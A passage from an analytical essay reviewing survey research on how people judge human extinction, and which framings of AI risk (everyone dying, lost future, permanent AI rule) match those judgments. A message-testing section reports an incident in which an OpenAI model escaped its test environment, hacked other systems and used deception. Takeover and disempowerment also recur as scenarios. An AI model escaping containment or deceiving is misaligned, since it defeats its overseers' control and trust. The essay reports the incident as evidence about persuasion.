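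This ranking looks very different from the 2019 funding result, which favored extinction risk, but the two methods also differed. Participants in 2019 compared extinction with other areas of government in a single rating, while participants in 2024 had to rank it against each named problem, which is closer to what a government does when it sets a budget.

Hopelessness does not seem to explain the low ranking. In 2022, 92% of the American participants said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Participants in Study 4 leaned toward agreeing that society could reduce it meaningfully this century (4.92 on a scale from 1 to 7). In 2024, participants thought governments could do the most (5.78 out of 7) and typical citizens the least (3.04). Coleman and colleagues point out that these questions are fairly crude. Someone can believe the risk is reducible in principle and still doubt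 that anyone knows how to reduce it, or think that extinction is bound to come eventually.

The median American in 2022 guessed that 2% of global income goes toward reducing the risk of extinction and said that 11% should. Probably few people would vote to spend that much, but the answer shows that people can want much more done about extinction without wanting it to be the top priority.

### Two attempts to change people's priorities

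Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people's priorities depend on their beliefs about how likely and how bad extinction is.

In Study 3, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people. They said how likely it would have to be for reducing it to be society's very highest priority. All the participants then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The researchers expected those who had considered the city first to see how much more is at stake in extinction and to prioritize reducing that risk at a lower probability.

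The median required chance was lower among participants who had considered the city first (9.5%) than in the control group (20%). This difference is tiny compared with the difference in stakes. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who goes by expected deaths and requires a 20% chance for the city should require only 0.0025% for the world.

Participants then chose how to divide limited resources between reducing extinction risks and each of five other issues: health care, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. They answered on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize reducing extinction risks). The averages were 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the city group, a difference that could easily be random, so halving the required chance had no detectable effect on what people wanted to fund.

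This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the city question changed what people's figures implied for only a minority. The share of people who required a higher chance than they estimated fell from 75% to 63%, so the question led about one person in eight to give figures implying that extinction should come first. If each of them had moved 1.5 points toward extinction on the priority scale, the overall average would have risen by less than 0.2. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, but it does make a large effect on average priorities unlikely.

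Study 4 tested the training in expected value, which had no effect on priorities. One exercise used the example of a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared, to show participants that preparing can be worthwhile even when the chance is low. Most participants understood the method (85% got at least two of three practice problems right), and the researchers told them to use it in the rest of the survey. The average priority score was −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. The required chance also barely changed (a median of 20% with training and 22% without).

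The training did lower the median estimated chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%, though the researchers had not expected a decrease. As a result, the share of people who required a higher chance than they estimated rose from 61% to 77%. Practice with probabilities may have made people more careful about giving high ones. This complicates the result for priorities, because participants may have given more weight to the harm while also thinking it less likely, and the two changes could have canceled out.

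Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The working-paper version, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), goes a little further and describes them as apparently "hard to change by reason-based interventions". But the control groups in the two experiments give a reason to doubt this. Both groups answered on the same scale about the same five issues, and both were Americans recruited from the same website, two months apart. The average was +0.54 in Study 3, which favors extinction as the priority, and −0.68 in Study 4, which favors the other issues. This 1.22-point gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question.

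The article's main text does not discuss the gap. One possible cause is that everyone in Study 3, including the control group, had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, while participants in Study 4 had not. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different people in different months. If it is right, a description of everyone dying affects people's priorities more than a lesson in multiplication does, and those priorities are not fixed.

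### Whether people who see extinction as worse want more done

Schubert and colleagues suggest an explanation for low spending on extinction risk that assumes people would want more done if they came to see extinction as worse. Coleman and colleagues' results make that assumption less certain.

The 2024 participants thought extinction was very bad, but on average they ranked it below law and order. Neglect of the lost future cannot fully explain this ranking, because the expected deaths alone (400 million at the median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction) are a strong reason to rank extinction higher. Whatever keeps people from doing so must also affect how they think about those deaths.

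One possible explanation is that people would rather relieve present suffering than prevent a disaster that may never come. Coleman and colleagues mention this but acknowledge that they did not examine it rigorously. People can meet the victims of homelessness and poor health care, and might feel that society owes those victims help first, even if the expected harm from extinction is greater.

The experiments do not disprove the assumption, because neither includes results on whether participants came to see extinction as worse. The city question lowered the chance at which people said they would put extinction first, and the training taught a way of weighing risks. Researchers could test the assumption directly by combining the two lines of research. They could give some people the reminder or the utopia text from 2019, check that more of them find extinction uniquely bad, and then ask everyone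 to rank the same eight issues. If the ranking stayed the same, campaigners who hope to win support by describing humanity's long future would have good reason to try something else.

### The limits of the evidence from China

Coleman and colleagues write that they found similar patterns in the United States and China. The evidence for China comes from three questions: how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They did not ask the Chinese participants for their reasons, have them rank extinction against other issues, or include them in the experiments.

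The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers recruited 202 people through Lucid, an online survey platform, and excluded 59 (29%) for failing an attention check. In the American survey that asked the same questions, 7% were excluded for this reason. The remaining 143 people in the Chinese sample had an average age of 35, and 38% were women. The professional translation into Mandarin makes it less likely that language distorted the answers, but a sample of 143 online survey respondents can't represent China's population.

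The researchers did not, in either country, compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors to rebuild. Their closest comparison was with the loss of the city of one million, which would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. So we do not know whether most people in China would choose the first difference, as people in Britain and the United States did. Coleman and colleagues say it would be valuable to compare preventing extinction with preventing other catastrophes.

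### Moral principles in seven countries

A larger survey covers more countries but is less directly about extinction. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,619 people online in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, about 500 in each. Between November 2024 and January 2025, respondents rated twelve principles about what people living today owe to future generations, on a scale from 0 to 6. One principle concerned the survival of the world, and others concerned avoiding harm, keeping the environment pure, or making future people as well off as people today.

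Hiromitsu and colleagues sort most of the principles into two groups, "Survival Justice", which covers preventing irreversible harm and keeping the conditions for collective life, and "Distributive Justice", which covers sharing benefits and burdens fairly between generations. Respondents in all seven countries rated the survival principles highly, but support for the distributive ones varied more. Japan's distributive score, for example, was about 0.49 points below the American one after adjusting for age, education and other differences, while its survival score was only 0.23 points below.

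This is some evidence, though not strong, that concern for humanity's survival extends beyond Britain and the United States. Respondents tended to rate most of the principles as good, and they could rate one highly without giving up another. The two groups also did not emerge clearly when the researchers analyzed everyone's answers together. The evidence for them comes largely from comparing average patterns across seven countries, which is a small number for inferring a universal structure. The respondents in the poorer countries were also younger and more urban than the population.

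The survey provides even less evidence about Parfit's question, because a person who rates the survival of the world at 6 out of 6 could choose either difference as the greater one. Near-extinction also involves enormous, irreversible harm, so it violates the survival principles too. One of these principles is about repaying what we received from earlier generations by helping later ones, which someone could accept without thinking about extinction.

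Hiromitsu and colleagues did find a gap between agreeing with principles and supporting action, similar to the one in Coleman and colleagues' results. They asked respondents which principles they would find persuasive as justifications for three government policies: higher taxes to limit climate change, higher taxes to reduce public debt, and bans on developing risky technologies such as AI. The principles about avoiding harm and ensuring survival were popular choices for all three policies, including the one about debt. But many of the people who found no principle persuasive had rated the principles positively, and in their written comments they often objected to the taxes or the bans.

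### People who expect the world to end

Religion and culture may also affect what people want done, partly through their beliefs about what would cause the end of the world. In *End of world beliefs are common* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026), Billet, White and colleagues studied these beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main survey of 1,409 Americans. The survey included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

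Nearly a third of the Americans in the main survey believed that the world would end in their lifetime. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was only 5%, but that was a different question. Billet said in an interview republished by LatestLY that by "the end of the world" some people mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilization, and others the destruction of the Earth. Some of these endings leave survivors, and some even lead to a utopia. So the first figure doesn't show how many people expect extinction, and it combines outcomes that Parfit wanted to separate.

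The researchers measured five features of each person's belief about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much personal control the person feels, and whether it will be good or bad. Participants then read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

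People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more serious. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures, which makes sense if they think nobody can or should prevent what God has decided. These links remained after the researchers controlled for general conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies.

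People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action against the threats. Billet suggested to DW that people can tolerate frightening threats if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. This may explain why they tolerated more risk, but it doesn't obviously explain why they supported such action.

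Beliefs like these could affect answers to the three-outcome question. Someone who expects the end of the world to lead to a better existence might not rank everyone's death as the worst outcome, and Schubert and colleagues would then have left them out of the second question. Or they might rank it worst but see little value in humanity's future on Earth. The paper's main text does not report results by religion, so it is unclear how often this happened. Such beliefs are more common in some countries than in others, so the results in Britain and the United States may be a poor guide to the rest of the world.

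All of Billet and colleagues' participants lived in the United States or Canada, and the religious groups in the main survey were Christians, Jews and Muslims. "The end of humanity" may mean something different in traditions that treat time as cyclical or teach reincarnation. The survey also measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, so it can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Alarm about nuclear war, for example, may lead a person to believe that the end is near.

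### A study in progress

An American project funded by the National Science Foundation, running from May 2025 to April 2028, could fill some of these gaps. ORI's *The End of the World* describes plans for nationally representative surveys and experiments, along with focus groups and interviews. ORI calls the project the first systematic study of the issue. This slightly overstates its novelty, given the five studies by Coleman and colleagues, although those did not use nationally representative samples.

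The ORI researchers will ask about human extinction and about catastrophes that might lead to it, such as huge asteroid impacts, very lethal pandemics and nuclear war. They also plan to ask how much people want done about these risks if it would take resources from other global problems, including basic needs. They start from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. Focus groups could show what people imagine happening to the survivors of a catastrophe, which the 2019 researchers left participants to decide. It is unclear from ORI's description whether participants will have to judge which of Parfit's two differences is greater.

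## Which descriptions of AI risk match these judgments

Very little of the evidence so far is about AI. Schubert and colleagues did not say what caused the catastrophe they described, and Coleman and colleagues mentioned AI only as one of several examples. People who warn about AI usually describe the disaster they fear in one of three ways. Some say AI would kill everyone now alive, and some say it would end humanity's future. Others describe enormous harm that leaves survivors, either in a ruined society or under the permanent control of AI systems.

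The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published it in May 2023. The statement doesn't explain what makes extinction so bad, so it doesn't favor any of the descriptions above.

A description of AI risk that matches what people already think may not persuade them to act, and it may be false even if it does.

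### Everyone alive would die

A listener needs only one moral belief to find this description terrible, that billions of deaths are terrible, and almost everyone has it. The listener also needs a factual belief that is harder to accept, that AI could really kill everyone. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) reports a poll of 2,407 American adults about the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The estimated median answer for Americans was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say there was no chance.

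The description fits the default judgment well, since most people choose the first difference when the question mentions only deaths. This is a problem for a speaker who wants to say that extinction is uniquely bad. Suppose a listener judges risks only by expected deaths, and hears that there is a 4% chance of an AI takeover that kills everyone and a 5% chance that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills 80% of people. In a world of 8 billion, each risk amounts to 320 million expected deaths. If the probability of the virus were above 5%, she should worry about it more than the takeover.

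People who choose the first difference may care about more than the number of deaths, but they all think extinction is less than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. If they also rank risks by expected harm, they should put the virus above the takeover whenever the virus is at least twice as likely.

In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), one reader guessed that most people find "everyone dies" and "some people survive in ruins" so awful that both warrant equal effort to prevent. Another called this position reasonable, but said it should make someone comparatively more concerned about engineered diseases and the misuse of AI than about AI taking over. The guess goes too far, since most participants in a 2019 study ranked everyone's death as worse than 80% dying. But the reply applies to anyone who thinks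 the difference between the two outcomes is small.

None of this is a problem for a speaker who only wants listeners to take AI seriously, because the expected deaths alone are alarming.

### Humanity's future would be lost

When someone who agrees with Parfit warns that AI could cause human extinction, they are warning of a loss beyond billions of deaths. To see the danger the same way, a listener must think it is a loss if future people or their achievements never exist, and must expect humanity's future to be long and good without the catastrophe.

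Far fewer people judge extinction this way. About a fifth of the public does by default, half or fewer do after the reminder, and a clear majority does only when promised a utopia.

Participants had to take that promise as given, but a real audience can reject it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), in which only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. In the summer of 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious played an optimistic script about AI to conservative and liberal Americans, who did not believe many of its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

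These results matter because people who describe a wonderful future often expect AI to bring it about. They ask listeners to believe that one technology could either kill everyone or cure nearly every disease. Listeners might find it easier to believe in a good future that humanity reaches slowly and without AI, but neither project reports testing that.

In the utopia version, extinction destroyed all human knowledge and culture. AI systems that killed everyone, however, could keep most of what humans had written down and, unlike an asteroid, might go on doing science. Someone who cares chiefly about happy human lives would find no comfort in this, but someone who values scientific progress for its own sake might think that part of the future had survived. A study could test whether people who object to extinction because of lost progress would still object if machines continued that progress.

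### Some people would survive

If AI caused a famine that killed most of humanity, and the survivors later rebuilt, the result would be close to the near-extinction outcome in the 2019 study. Someone who accepts that this could happen can find it very grave without holding any particular view about the distant future. Most people judge such a catastrophe to be more than half as bad as extinction.

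Schubert and colleagues studied extinction and set aside existential risks that would drastically curtail humanity's potential without killing everyone. Their findings therefore don't directly cover scenarios in which people survive but never regain power. Debates about AI often include both kinds of risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists both the marginalization and the extinction of humanity as possible results of losing control of AI, and adds that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic. Insiders often give their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization.

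*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, has the same ambiguity. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10% might think that if things go wrong, extinction is very likely, or that nearly everyone would live on without any say in what happens. The survey question combines death and survival, which are very different outcomes in Parfit's question.

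People will find permanent disempowerment as grave as extinction only if they believe it would be permanent and think that those who go on eating, working and raising children under AI rule have lost something comparable to their lives. There is little evidence on how many people think so. For *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4. The average was above 2 ("somewhat concerned") both for people ceding more and more control to AI and for low-quality AI content. The list did not include extinction, so the ratings can't be used to compare it with disempowerment.

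Permanent disempowerment would also change what an answer to Parfit's question means. As before, N is the number of people alive and L is the badness of losing the future, measured in deaths. Suppose that an AI takes control without killing anyone, and that this destroys a share *s* of the future's value. The difference between no catastrophe and the takeover is then *s*L. Going from the takeover to extinction kills N people and destroys the rest of the future, so that difference is N + (1 − *s*)L. The first is greater only if

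(2*s* − 1)L > N.

If the takeover destroys 90% of the future's value, L must be more than 1.25N, which is 10 billion deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives is about a million times that, if each life counts as much as a death. The table shows how two people with opposite values would answer.

| What the person cares about | Middle outcome: 80% die and the survivors recover | Middle outcome: nobody dies, but AI rules forever |
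|---|---|---|
| Only deaths | First difference | Second difference |
| Mainly the long future | Second difference | First difference |

Replacing near-extinction with permanent AI rule would reverse the answers. Under the 2019 scoring, the person who cares only about deaths would count as finding extinction uniquely bad, and the person who shares Parfit's values would not. (Real answers would be less tidy, because cruelty toward people now alive would add to the first difference.) We therefore can't use the 2019 percentages to infer how the public would compare extinction with permanent AI rule.

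### Studies that name AI as the cause

Nobody appears to have published a study of Parfit's question with AI as the cause, or with permanent loss of control as the middle outcome. Participants in the 2019 study probably did not have AI in mind. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, 58% climate change, and 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

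Naming AI as the cause could change people's answers. Anger at the companies responsible might draw attention to the victims, as the question of who started a nuclear war might, and some participants might not believe the scenario. Coleman and colleagues recommend testing whether people judge extinction differently when researchers name a single cause.

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, come closest to the missing study. In October 2023 they surveyed 396 registered voters in the United States and 118 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked about 18 risks from advanced AI, three of which resemble the outcomes discussed here:

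- **Dystopia:** AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes a form of government that most of humanity does not accept.
- **Civilizational collapse:** AI causes global anarchy, for example through a famine that kills so many people that governments cannot survive.
- **Extinction:** AI leads to human extinction, with no further description.

Respondents estimated the chance of each risk within the next decade or two. They then rated how "impactful" it might be for society on a 100-point slider, with five evenly spaced labels running from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Both voters and experts thought the existential risks were much less likely than the other kinds, but much more impactful. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for likelihood and impact across the 18 risks. Voters who thought an AI takeover of government would have a large impact also tended to think the same of collapse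 (a correlation of 0.74) and extinction (0.66).

These correlations don't show that voters found the three outcomes equally bad. If one voter rated takeover at 40 and extinction at 80, and another rated them at 60 and 100, the ratings would be perfectly correlated even though both voters rated extinction 40 points higher. The statistical tests of likelihood and impact also group the three outcomes together.

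The slider is a bigger obstacle, because its midpoint is labeled "moderate" and its maximum is 100. To show that the step from collapse to extinction is greater than the step from no harm to collapse, a voter would have to rate collapse below 50, which means calling worldwide anarchy and mass famine less than a moderate impact. Hardly anyone who agrees with Parfit would do that, so the survey could not have detected his view even if every voter held it.

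### What moves people to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages about AI risk would be most likely to persuade people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times.

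Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers, who work at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, have a strategy to defend. They argue that campaigners should start with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover catastrophic risks. They believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious wish to belittle it, but they had already argued at length that messages about extinction don't work.

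The scores are relative, so some theme has to come last even if every message moves people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can lower its average a lot. Leaving out one line about AI as a therapist, for example, raises the mental health average to zero. The extinction messages may likewise have been weak examples of their kind.

Even a perfect version of this test would be weak evidence of how bad people think extinction is. Hardly anyone thinks losing jobs is worse than everyone dying, yet the jobs messages did better. People may not sign a petition about an outcome they consider the worst imaginable, perhaps because they doubt it will happen.

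Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate extinction to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. The explanation about avoiding death looks doubtful given their own results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better even though they presumably remind people of death too.

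Doubt was already common in the June 2023 poll, in which 59% of American adults agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited another 1,101 Americans and analyzed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
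| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

No category of objection was that extinction would not be very bad. Most of the objections concern whether or when it would happen. The largest category is harder to interpret, because the wording of the CAIS statement encourages people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", which could mean that it would do less harm or that it was less likely to do any. People also can't always identify their real reasons, and the sample did not represent the American population.

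These were also reactions to the AI of 2023, when one respondent pointed out that Siri still struggled to take dictation. Engagious ran its "dial test" groups three years later, in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. In the first round, they heard a scripted argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

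In the second round, the script replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed future catastrophes as implausible fearmongering. The firm gives no figures and also changed other parts of the script, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the new script apparently succeeded by making a catastrophe seem possible, without telling people anything new about how bad it would be.

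In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Persuading people to support a policy may therefore not require making them worry about those risks.

Neuroscience News describes three preregistered experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does today. The stories made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they still worried more about present harms.

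### An audience at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. The moderator, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after, so Kestin and Soares were measuring the effect of their own event.

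Eighty-nine people twice estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the shift, because 54 people did not change their answer and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

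Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a national poll in July 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The audience was clearly unusual, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 73 of the 89 were at least moderately familiar with the argument. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

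The event shows that an argument about everyone dying can raise the estimates of people willing to come and listen to it. No comparison group heard a talk about the lost future or about life under AI rule, so we don't know whether this description works better than those two. Kestin and Soares also did not ask how bad extinction would be, so we can't tell which difference these people would have called greater.

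The audience's estimate also doesn't show how dangerous AI is. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% when asked a similar question that didn't assume companies would go ahead unimpeded. The two groups differed in what they knew, why they took part and how much AI had advanced when they answered. Finding out which estimate is closer to the truth would require studying what AI systems can do and whether people can control them.
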